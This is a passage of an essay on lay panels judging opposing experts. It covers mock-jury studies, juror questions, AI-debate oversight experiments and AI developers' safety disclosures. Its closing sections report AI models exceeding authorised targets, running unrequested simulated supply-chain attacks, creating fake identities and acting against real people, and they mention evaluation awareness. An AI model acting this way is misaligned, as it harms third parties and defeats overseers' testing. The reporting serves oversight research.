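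Thibaut and Walker also found that people generally considered adversarial procedure fairer, but they did not conclude that it was best for every question. *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) separates disputes about truth, of which scientific disagreement is the clearest case, from disputes about how to divide benefits and burdens. They argued that in disputes over benefits and burdens, the parties should control the presentation of the case because they know their own interests. In a dispute about truth, a disinterested and competent third party should control both the inquiry and the decision. For mixed disputes, they suggested two stages, with scientists settling the scientific question first.

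This resembles Kantrowitz's division of labour, but Kantrowitz kept the opposing advocates in the scientific stage. Some legal scholars also wanted judges with more expertise. Jurs proposes a federal court specialising in scientific cases, and quotes Harold Korn's 1966 complaint that the judicial system had "an extreme tolerance for low-accuracy results" built into it. A government that wants ordinary citizens to decide cannot leave decisions entirely to specialist judges, so it needs to know how well laypeople judge between experts in a good hearing.

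### A mock trial with a better and a worse expert

The most informative test is by Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*. They wrote a trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals at his workplace. One expert described a study that linked PCBs to cancer in rats, and the other described a study that found no link. One study was strong, with a control group, a realistic way of giving the rats PCBs, and approval in peer review. The other had none of these. Some mock jurors heard the strong study from the plaintiff's expert and others from the defendant's, so jurors could not score well just by sympathizing with sick workers or with companies.

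Salerno and colleagues gave 1,887 students a questionnaire on "need for cognition", the inclination to think hard. They then put 192 students on 32 juries of six, each with three people from the top third of scores and three from the bottom third. Everyone listened to an audio recording of the trial, gave an individual verdict, discussed the case for up to half an hour and then gave a second individual verdict.

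All jurors heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. The experts were about equal on these points, so the attacks did not help jurors judge the research. Half the juries also heard a lawyer cross-examine the weaker expert about the flaws in his study.

Salerno and colleagues scored each individual verdict from 1, for complete confidence in the verdict that the weak study supported, to 22, for complete confidence in the one that the strong study supported. Jurors who heard about the flaws in the research did better. The statistical model puts the improvement at 4.17 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.85 to 6.49. The plain averages suggest a much smaller benefit:

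| Average rating | Heard about the research flaws: before, after discussion | Heard only about credentials: before, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdict (1–22) | 16.28, 17.51 | 15.27, 16.52 |
| Credibility of stronger expert (1–6) | 4.52, 5.07 | 4.64, 4.76 |
| Credibility of weaker expert (1–6) | 4.45, 3.52 | 4.88, 4.36 |

The groups differ by only about one point on the 22-point scale, both before and after discussion. Salerno and colleagues report that discussion helped jurors only when they had heard about the research. Among jurors who had not heard about it, they found that those with a low need for cognition became less accurate, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. But the plain averages rose by almost the same amount in both conditions, so it is hard to be confident that discussion alone didn't help.

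Cross-examination looks more effective in the credibility ratings. Before discussion, jurors who had heard about the flaws considered the two experts almost equally credible. Afterwards, they rated the stronger expert about a point and a half higher than the weaker one. Among jurors who had heard only about credentials, the gap after discussion was 0.4 points. Many jurors seem to have given weight to the flaws only after discussing them, perhaps because someone on the jury explained what a control group is for.

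The juries did worse as groups than one might expect from these averages. Only 13 of the 32 agreed on the verdict that the strong study supported. About a fifth reached no agreement, so roughly a dozen unanimously chose the wrong verdict. The case was short and the flaws were simple, and half the juries had heard a lawyer point them out.

Salerno and colleagues also transcribed the discussions and classified 1,642 comments about the experts. About 80 per cent were about the substance of the testimony, and 14 per cent relied on matters such as credentials or fees. They tested competing predictions that comments of the latter kind would distract a jury from the research or would help jurors who were already right to persuade the rest. Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to credentials and the like were more likely to reach the right verdict, which fits the second prediction.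 The result is statistically weak (p = .048), and the 95 per cent interval given for it includes zero.

A more detailed analysis suggests that mentioning an expert's credentials or fees helped only jurors who already favoured the right verdict. When these jurors did so, their juries were more likely to reach that verdict, and fellow jurors rated them as more persuasive. The pattern appeared only on juries that had heard about the flaws in the research. A juror who had noticed the missing control group could perhaps win over someone who found that point dull by adding that the expert always worked for companies.

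This is a plausible account of how a panel reaches agreement, but the experiment does not establish it. Jurors chose whether to discuss credentials, and the coders did not record which expert a remark favoured. The experts' credentials were equal by design, so discussing them could not systematically lead juries to favour the wrong expert. In a dispute over an AI model, the company's witnesses might have more impressive careers but weaker evidence, in which case discussing credentials could help the wrong side.

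### Better judgement or general scepticism

An opposing expert may make a panel better at telling good research from bad, so that it trusts the flawed expert less and the sound one as much as before, or she may make it suspicious of experts in general. These effects are easy to confuse because both would lower the panel's trust in a developer with bad evidence, but general suspicion would also lower its trust in a developer with good evidence.

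Earlier experiments gave little support to the hope that judgement would improve. In *Reasoning About Scientific Evidence* (1999), Margaret Bull Kovera and colleagues staged a trial about a hostile workplace and varied the quality of the research behind the expert's testimony. Cross-examination that drew on scientific knowledge did not make the mock jurors noticeably better at judging that quality.

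In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Lora Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either good or bad. The transcript contained no opposing expert, ordinary opposing testimony, or opposing testimony that explained the problems in the first expert's methods. Jurors who read opposing testimony convicted more often, regardless of the quality of the defence research. Explaining the problems in the methods made no difference. Levett and Kovera concluded that the opposing expert had made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony.

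That kind of scepticism favours one side, because a panel that dismisses both experts will fall back on what it believed before or on the rule for unproven cases. General scepticism will block a model's release if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, but allow it if critics have to prove that the model is dangerous.

Salerno and colleagues found no such general loss of trust, since the stronger expert's credibility rose. They suggest that some earlier studies found cross-examination ineffective because those studies left out the jury's discussion. Their own ratings fit this explanation, because the gap between the two experts appeared only after the discussion. But they had no group that waited half an hour and rated the experts again without talking, so some of the change may have come from having time to think.

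*Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), a summary published by the Fahs-Beck Fund, a research funder, describes a smaller experiment. Fifty-five students heard a civil trial with one high-quality and one low-quality expert, and half of them heard a cross-examination of both. Cross-examination helped jurors recognise the flawed expert, especially jurors who were less inclined to think hard. Discussion also moved jurors towards the better expert, and it most helped less thoughtful jurors who had heard no cross-examination. In the PCB trial, similar jurors' judgements seemed to get worse after discussion when they had heard only an attack on credentials. Perhaps a poor cross-examination is worse for such jurors than none, though 55 students are too few to settle that.

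For a lay panel, the content of the questions may therefore matter more than the presence of an opponent. Ordinary lawyers are at a disadvantage in choosing those questions. Salerno and colleagues note that lawyers have difficulty distinguishing good research from bad, and that trial manuals often advise them not to attack an expert's science unless they understand it as well as the expert does. In Kantrowitz's and Pamuk's designs, scientists ask the questions, which should reduce this problem.

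### What mock juries leave out

These experimenters could measure accuracy only because they had decided in advance which expert was better. Salerno and colleagues count a verdict as accurate if it agrees with the stronger study. This reasonably measures whether jurors can recognise good research, but a strong study can still reach a false conclusion, and a panel may have to choose between two good studies that disagree.

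In the PCB trial, the right side also had an advantage it would not have in a real dispute. The cross-examiner criticized only the weaker expert's research, and every criticism was sound. In a real hearing, the other side would criticize the strong study too, sometimes with trivial or misleading points, and the panel would have to tell the real flaws from the invented ones. The trial cannot show whether laypeople can do this. The jurors also heard honest descriptions of both studies, with no evidence withheld.

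The jurors in that trial were on average 19 years old, spent about two hours on the case and were not judging a real defendant. Salerno and colleagues cite research that finds little difference between students and other adults in most mock-jury studies, but they would still like to see the study repeated with older people. The short time may matter more. Jurors in a citizens' jury have days to question the expert about a control group, while the mock jurors could only listen.

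### What real jurors ask

Arizona requires its civil courts to let jurors submit written questions for witnesses, unless the judge has a good reason to refuse. The lawyers can object out of the jury's hearing. For *Juror Questions During Trial* (2006), Diamond, Rose and colleagues examined all 829 questions that jurors submitted in 50 trials there, an average of about 17 per trial. They also had video recordings of the testimony and, unusually, of the juries' private discussions.

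In many of the questions, jurors asked a witness to clarify something or fill a gap. Almost half were what Diamond and colleagues call cross-checking, in which a juror compares one piece of evidence with another to judge whether a witness is credible or a story is plausible. One juror asked, "How tall is Mr. X?" An expert had used Mr. X as a stand-in for the plaintiff when reconstructing an accident. The juror didn't need training in accident research to see that the reconstruction would be misleading if the two men differed much in height.

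Jurors' questions for experts generally dealt with the content of the evidence and not just with the experts' credentials. Mock jurors had shown a similar focus, with four-fifths of their comments about experts on substance, but these jurors were ordinary citizens deciding real cases. Few of the 829 questions seemed designed to prove a point, and Diamond and colleagues saw little sign that asking questions turned jurors into advocates, as opponents of the practice had feared.

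They also found that the questions added little time, roughly in line with a New Jersey estimate of half an hour per trial. Even so, in a national survey they cite, judges and lawyers reported that only 15 per cent of state trials and 11 per cent of federal trials allowed the practice.

It is harder to tell whether letting jurors ask questions makes verdicts more accurate, because real trials offer no independent way to check the verdict. Diamond and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 160 cases in 33 states to allow or forbid juror questions. Jurors who could ask questions rated themselves better informed. In a Colorado experiment with 239 criminal trials, jurors who could ask questions were more likely to say they had enough information to reach a correct decision. But people can feel well informed and still be wrong. For example, jurors who have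 seen seven passed tests may feel no need to see an eighth.

Arizona's jurors also had help that members of a citizens' jury often lack. They asked their questions after lawyers for both sides had questioned the witness, so they could concentrate on what still didn't fit. By then the parties had usually been able to obtain each other's records through discovery. A juror in a hearing on an AI model could ask the developer's engineer how many tests the company ran. That question is as simple as the one about Mr X's height, but the answer would be harder to check than a height, which anyone with a tape measure could have confirmed.

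## Two AI advisers before a human judge, 2018 to 2026

A juror may be unable to check a witness's answer, even to a simple question. AI researchers expect the same problem with their own systems, which may come to know more than the people who supervise them. One proposed remedy is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a lay human judge. The researchers choose questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often the judge is right.

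### How the debate protocol works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the exchange as a game:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

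In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every advantage of each place. Each attacks what seems the weakest point in the other's case, until they reach something the judge can settle.

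Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI systems. A system would learn which arguments win by repeatedly debating copies of itself, and could then answer questions without a debate. This training would encourage honesty only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim they say experiments have to test.

The theoretical case for using two advisers comes from computer science. Suppose the judge is a program that can do only short calculations. With one adviser to supply solutions, it can answer questions whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. If two opposed advisers debate and play perfectly, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

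For example, if a debater gives a false total for the prime numbers below a billion, its count for either the lower or the upper half of the range must also be false. The opponent says which half, the debater has to split that count again, and the opponent chooses again. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

The proof holds only if the debaters never miss the decisive point and the judge never gets the last small step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the proof only an analogy for debates before people. They worry that people may keep their initial beliefs, and suggest a majority vote of several judges as one protection.

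In their first experiment, the judge was a program rather than a human. Two other programs looked at a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it by revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false reading in advance, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time.

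The debaters in that experiment could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport any. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential, because two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The protocol also differs from a trial in two ways. First, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Most later experiments removed this choice by assigning one debater the true answer and the other a false one. Second, a debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's several arguments, whereas a lawyer can lose a point and still win the case. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges may find this rule unnatural.

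### Early results with a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked difficult questions about long science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one of the two answers. They picked the adviser's answer at random, so it was wrong half the time.

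The debaters in the main experiment were people, mostly from a university debating team. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Debate's advantage disappeared when the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters helped when the judge could not see the text. Kenton and colleagues, using AI models as judges, found weak effects or none on tasks where the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes from this history that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge checking arguments better.

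Debaters who find evidence would still help 24 citizens who have a few days and a system card hundreds of pages long. But the debaters in these experiments could find the decisive passage because they both had the whole story.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposite beliefs

Few judges have any opinion about the plot of an obscure story, but many people judging a public dispute will have made up their minds beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones.

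The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. In a debate, one copy argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a verdict that was correct about half the time. Both formats had three rounds, during which the judges could question the advisers. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the rounds.

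| Judges | Correct in debate: before, after | Sessions | Correct in consultancy: before, after | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 448 | 61.4%, 60.0% | 448 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2%, 71.1% | 232 | 63.4%, 56.0% | 227 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0%, 69.0% | 216 | 59.3%, 64.3% | 221 |

Rahman and colleagues compared the final accuracy of the two formats. Debate was ahead by 10 percentage points overall and by about 15 among mainstream judges, and both differences were statistically significant. Its 4.7-point lead among sceptical judges could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

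Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. A single adviser made sceptics somewhat more accurate and mainstream judges less accurate. Mainstream judges gave up a correct verdict in 22.9 per cent of consultancies but only 8.6 per cent of debates. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial verdict, mainstream judges were still right at the end in only 39.5 per cent of sessions, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. People who trust scientific authorities may also be readier to trust an adviser who cites journal articles, though that is a guess.

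Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Always reporting 50 per cent confidence would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancies.

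These results come from only 68 people, who each judged several claims, so they are less reliable than results from 896 separate judges would be. Judges still got three in ten verdicts wrong after a debate.

### New technologies, with one judge or several

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each judge a single dispute, so no judge could learn from an earlier one. They report five experiments with 507 participants. The disputes concerned ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about, including quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic airliners.

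Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the government supported exploratory research but lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge chose again. In consultancy, the researchers assigned a single copy a statement to defend, and the judge could ask it questions.

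| Condition | Judges | Correct before | Correct after the advisers | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

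The last two sample sizes are calculated from Carro and colleagues' subgroup percentages. The five conditions add up to 493 judges, 14 fewer than the stated total.

Carro and colleagues mainly tested each condition against its own starting point. The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent was the only statistically significant change in the table (p = .028, after correction for multiple tests). They also compared the two single-judge debate conditions and found almost the same final accuracy in both. They report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish that the groups differ.

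A rough calculation from the published percentages partly fills the gap. Final accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 6 points lower to 24 points higher. Accuracy rose about 19 points more with debate than with consultancy, with an interval from roughly 2 to 36, but the debate group had started 10 points lower and so had more room to rise.

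The 57.6 per cent represents 53 of 92 judges, which is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues had made the false statements plausible, and the judges at first chose them more often than not. Debate corrected much of that error, since 19 judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 the other way. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

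As in the COVID-19 study, the researchers also recorded the judges' broader beliefs, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent among the 45 debate judges with a mistaken general belief, and from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent among the 47 with a correct one. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. If the pattern is real, debate helps judges with mistaken beliefs more, but still leaves more than half of them with the wrong answer.

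The highest accuracy in the study came from combining the votes of judges who never met. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read debates in three of the experiments, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. With ordinary majority voting, the share of groups that were right rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With weighted voting, in which a more confident judge's vote counts for more, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both rises were significant, but weighted voting beat ordinary voting by only two groups out of 72.

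A panel of judges should expect voting to make it more accurate when a debate has left most people with the right answer, and less accurate when it has not. If three independent judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

The judges who really did meet discussed the dispute in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes. Afterwards, their accuracy was almost unchanged and their confidence was higher. But in the mock trial about PCBs, jurors seemed to grasp the flaws in the weaker study only after discussing them. Those jurors had up to half an hour, and a few minutes may be too short for one person to explain a point to another. Until someone tests longer discussions, a citizens' jury could record each juror's opinion privately before and after the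 discussion, so that the organisers would know whether talking had changed the result.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI models as judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop was not quite significant. The models probably knew many of the answers from their training and so had less to learn from a debate. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates.

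### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate looks good in these studies partly because the alternative, consultancy, performs so badly. In consultancy, researchers tell a single adviser to argue for a false answer about half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this can make consultancy artificially weak. An adviser free to choose would usually defend the answer it thought correct, and a judge who simply believed it might do well. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the adviser works out its own answer and then argues for it.

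Michael and colleagues deliberately chose the harsher version of consultancy, in which the adviser is assigned an answer, to represent the worst case. Developers often train AI models on human approval, and if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training may produce models that only sound truthful. Using the worst case is a sensible way to test a safeguard, but it does not measure how much a second adviser adds to ordinary expert advice.

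In the COVID-19 study, judges reached the correct verdict in about 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant argued for it, and in about 37 per cent when the consultant argued for the wrong one. With debate, they were right in 70 per cent. On these figures, a single adviser who is right about 70 per cent of the time would do as well as a debate, and one who is right more often would do better.

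But average accuracy may be the wrong measure for a decision about safety. Suppose 100 AI models come before lay panels, 90 of them are safe, and the developer's adviser always argues that the model is safe. If the panels responded as the COVID-19 judges did, they would refuse about 14 safe models and approve about 6 of the 10 dangerous ones. If debate were 70 per cent accurate for both kinds of model, the panels would refuse 27 safe models and approve 3 dangerous ones. Panels with the single adviser would make more correct decisions, about 79 compared with 70. Debate would still be better if approving a dangerous model did much more harm than delaying a safe one.

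These numbers are only an illustration. A real panel might know that most models had turned out to be safe, and would then judge differently. But the example still shows that before choosing a procedure, an organiser has to estimate how often the developer is right and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

A real developer falls somewhere between the two versions of consultancy. Like the adviser in open consultancy, it can choose its position, and it may decide against a release after seeing its own tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But once it has asked for permission, its witnesses will argue for release whether or not the model is safe, so the panel learns very little from the mere fact that they call it safe.

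Elasky and colleagues tested debate against open consultancy, the fairer baseline, using AI judges, programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, the same model also served as a critic, which was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Debate improved the judging for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The improvements ranged from 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

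Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the number of wrong answers the judge accepted. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to treat an objection as one more opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

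A specialist in AI testing would easily meet the requirement that she spot errors better than the panel. It is much less certain that citizens could check her objections. A judge model can work through a sample input to see whether a program fails, but citizens cannot rerun a biology test. They could check only objections that take no expertise to judge, such as a claim that the company's own records contradict its report.

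Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism of the proposed answer gave nearly all the benefit, and the rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. If this is also true of people, a panel that could not hold a full hearing might gain a lot from one good written critique. But the result comes from problems where an objection can usually be judged right or wrong without hearing a reply. In a dispute over what a test means, the developer's reply may be the only thing that exposes a bad objection.

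### From AI debaters to human experts

The study by Michael and colleagues gives the best reason to think that the benefit does not depend on AI debaters, because its largest effect came with human debaters. Some of the judges' mistakes also seem avoidable. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the true answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better-prepared debater might have used. In about a third, the judge had stopped the debate too early, which a fixed timetable at the hearing would prevent.

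All these experiments, however, had advantages that a hearing on an AI model would lack. Their questions had known answers, which tend to be in the published record, where both debaters can find them. When a company asks to release a model, nobody yet knows how it will behave in use, and the best answer may be that nobody can tell from the tests. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. The judges in the later experiments had to choose between a true statement and a false one, so they could not reward such an admission.

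Having exactly two answers also makes a judge's task easier, because a judge who finds a serious flaw in one can safely choose the other. In a real dispute, the developer and the critic may both have overstated their cases, so a flaw in one case is little evidence for the other. Carro and colleagues instructed their debaters to keep to a consistent line so that they would not drift towards the same position. Human experts often do drift together once they compare their views, as Mazur found in his small trials of the science court.

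The debaters in each debate were also equally able, since both were copies of one model or, in the study with human debaters, mostly members of the same debating team. The debater defending the correct answer could therefore usually find a reply if there was one. In a hearing, a critic who knows the model less well than the developer's witnesses do might miss the reply even when she is right.

Both debaters also had access to the same evidence, whether that was a story, reference sources or shared training. The software verified quotations, so debaters could not use false ones, and leaving out a passage was risky because the opponent could supply it. A developer that keeps its test records to itself is like a debater who alone has read the story, and no experiment described here tested such a debate.

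In other ways the experiments were harder than a hearing. The COVID-19 sessions averaged only about 11 minutes. A citizens' jury has more time, which might raise accuracy above 70 per cent, but the lack of shared evidence might lower it by more. The experiments give no basis for estimating the size of either effect.

### When only one side has the stronger system

Equal ability will be harder to arrange if some advocates use AI and others do not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, which were all British policy questions. They spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000.

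The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

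In another experiment, professional canvassers and an AI model asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again some months later, most of the change in opinions had faded and they detected no effect on a new donation. This fading would do little to protect a panel that votes on the last day of a hearing.

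The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and the number of claims was closely related to how far opinions moved.

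People were also very poor at noticing false claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones, and their sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. Their situation was closer to consultancy than to the debate studies, because they had no opposing debater to point out errors. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only whether opinions changed, not whether they became more accurate.

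Suppose a developer's witnesses use such a system to prepare and answer questions while their critic works alone. She could not answer 37 claims as fast as the other side could make them. The panel would see many points without a reply and might infer that she had none. Goldman thought a layperson could cautiously treat the ability to reply as a sign of expertise. The more claims she left unanswered, the more the hearing would resemble a consultancy with a very persuasive adviser.

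The tie under restricted conditions suggests that giving both sides the same number of words and the same time would reduce the advantage. Organisers could do this cheaply, but some of the advantage would remain because a company could use AI beforehand to find its 12 most effective claims. The rule that a debater can lose on a single refuted point would also help, because 37 claims would then give an opponent 37 targets. In an ordinary hearing, one refuted claim among 37 hardly matters. The organisers would have to explain the rule to the panel and persuade its members to follow it.

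These results may not apply to a hearing. The conversations were private, written and typically about 14 minutes long, and the questions were about policy, where opinions can shift without anyone being right or wrong. Nobody in the study argued against the AI in front of the person it was trying to persuade. An opponent with time to answer might cancel much of the AI's advantage.

Giving the critic an equally strong system would restore some of the balance, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that even when both sides have the best AI, the companies that build it can influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a hearing on an AI model, one of those companies would be a party, and a critic who used that company's model to prepare her case would depend on the developer she was questioning.

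## What AI developers disclose, and what an opponent could check, 2025 to 2026

A critic of a frontier AI model has much less information than the debaters in the AI experiments, who both worked from the same sources. Most of what she can read comes from the developer, or from outside testers who needed the developer's permission.

### What the panel would receive

The main document developers publish is the system card. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. OpenAI ran most of the tests in the card, which also includes results from outside organisations such as SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security company. As the card's publisher, OpenAI decided how much of their work to include.

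A panel with little time might read only OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which presents the seven points that the company considers most important. One is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. Another, less favorable point is that Astra has become harder to monitor. In the card, the paragraph on alignment mentions "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness" (a model's ability to notice that it is being tested). The summary has the same paragraph without that warning, an omission that a critic can find by comparing the two texts.

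OpenAI has also changed the card since its release. On 9 September it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and it removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on some health tests, which it had run with the wrong configuration. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, but a panel that voted in the first week would not have seen them.

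A risk report covers the overall danger from a developer's models, taking its safeguards into account, while a system card mostly describes one release. Anthropic rebuilt its safety policy around risk reports in February 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has run a pilot risk report and sent developers a questionnaire for it. OpenAI still only aspires to produce a full safety case.

| Document | Who runs the tests | Who decides what to publish | Who can repeat the work |
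|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Mostly the developer | The developer | Anyone, for public tests of the released model; otherwise only people with the developer's data |
| Risk report | Mostly the developer | Its author, who may need the developer's approval | Very few people, because it draws on internal information |
| Safety case | The developer, with some outside testers | The developer | Reviewers whom the developer admits |
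| Outside test before release | The outside tester | The tester, often after the developer's review | Another tester with the same access |

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same kind of agreement for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

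Results obtained under these terms can still be correct, but a panel should ask every outside tester whether she could have published an unfavourable one. If she could not, her favourable report is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel cannot tell whether unfavourable results were withheld.

### Two tests with opposite results

A panel would want to know whether a model stays within the limits its user sets. When OpenAI launched Astra, it had encouraging results from its own test. Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket.

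The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found the opposite ranking. It tested in simulation whether the models would carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked to. In such an attack, the attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

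Both results may be correct. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These separate programs detect and block dangerous activity in the public version. The 29.2 per cent figure also counts completed attacks, so some of the increase could come from Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to break the rules. A panel that saw only one of the two tests would have no reason to consider these explanations, and would conclude that Astra was the better-behaved or the worse-behaved model depending on which test it saw.

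Not every document reported the second kind of result. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. The system card describes these tests, but the *Safety overview*, which most laypeople would find easier to read, does not mention them. AISI published its post on 28 September, 25 days after the release, so a panel that met on launch day would have had only OpenAI's description of the independent testers' findings.

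Outside testers also make choices that someone should question. AISI itself disclosed that AI agents in its July cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI notes in its account of the tests that AISI had given the agents live internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it, and that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. On 23 October AISI published a further examination of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved this way. A critic who relied on AISI's results would also have to defend its test conditions.

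An opponent could ask who sets the pass mark in OpenAI's biology tests. The Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a more serious Critical level. In biology, Critical means roughly that the model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or could complete the whole process without a person. OpenAI had used three tests for this level. For the model Astra, it retired two of them and added three new ones. Astra fell below the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

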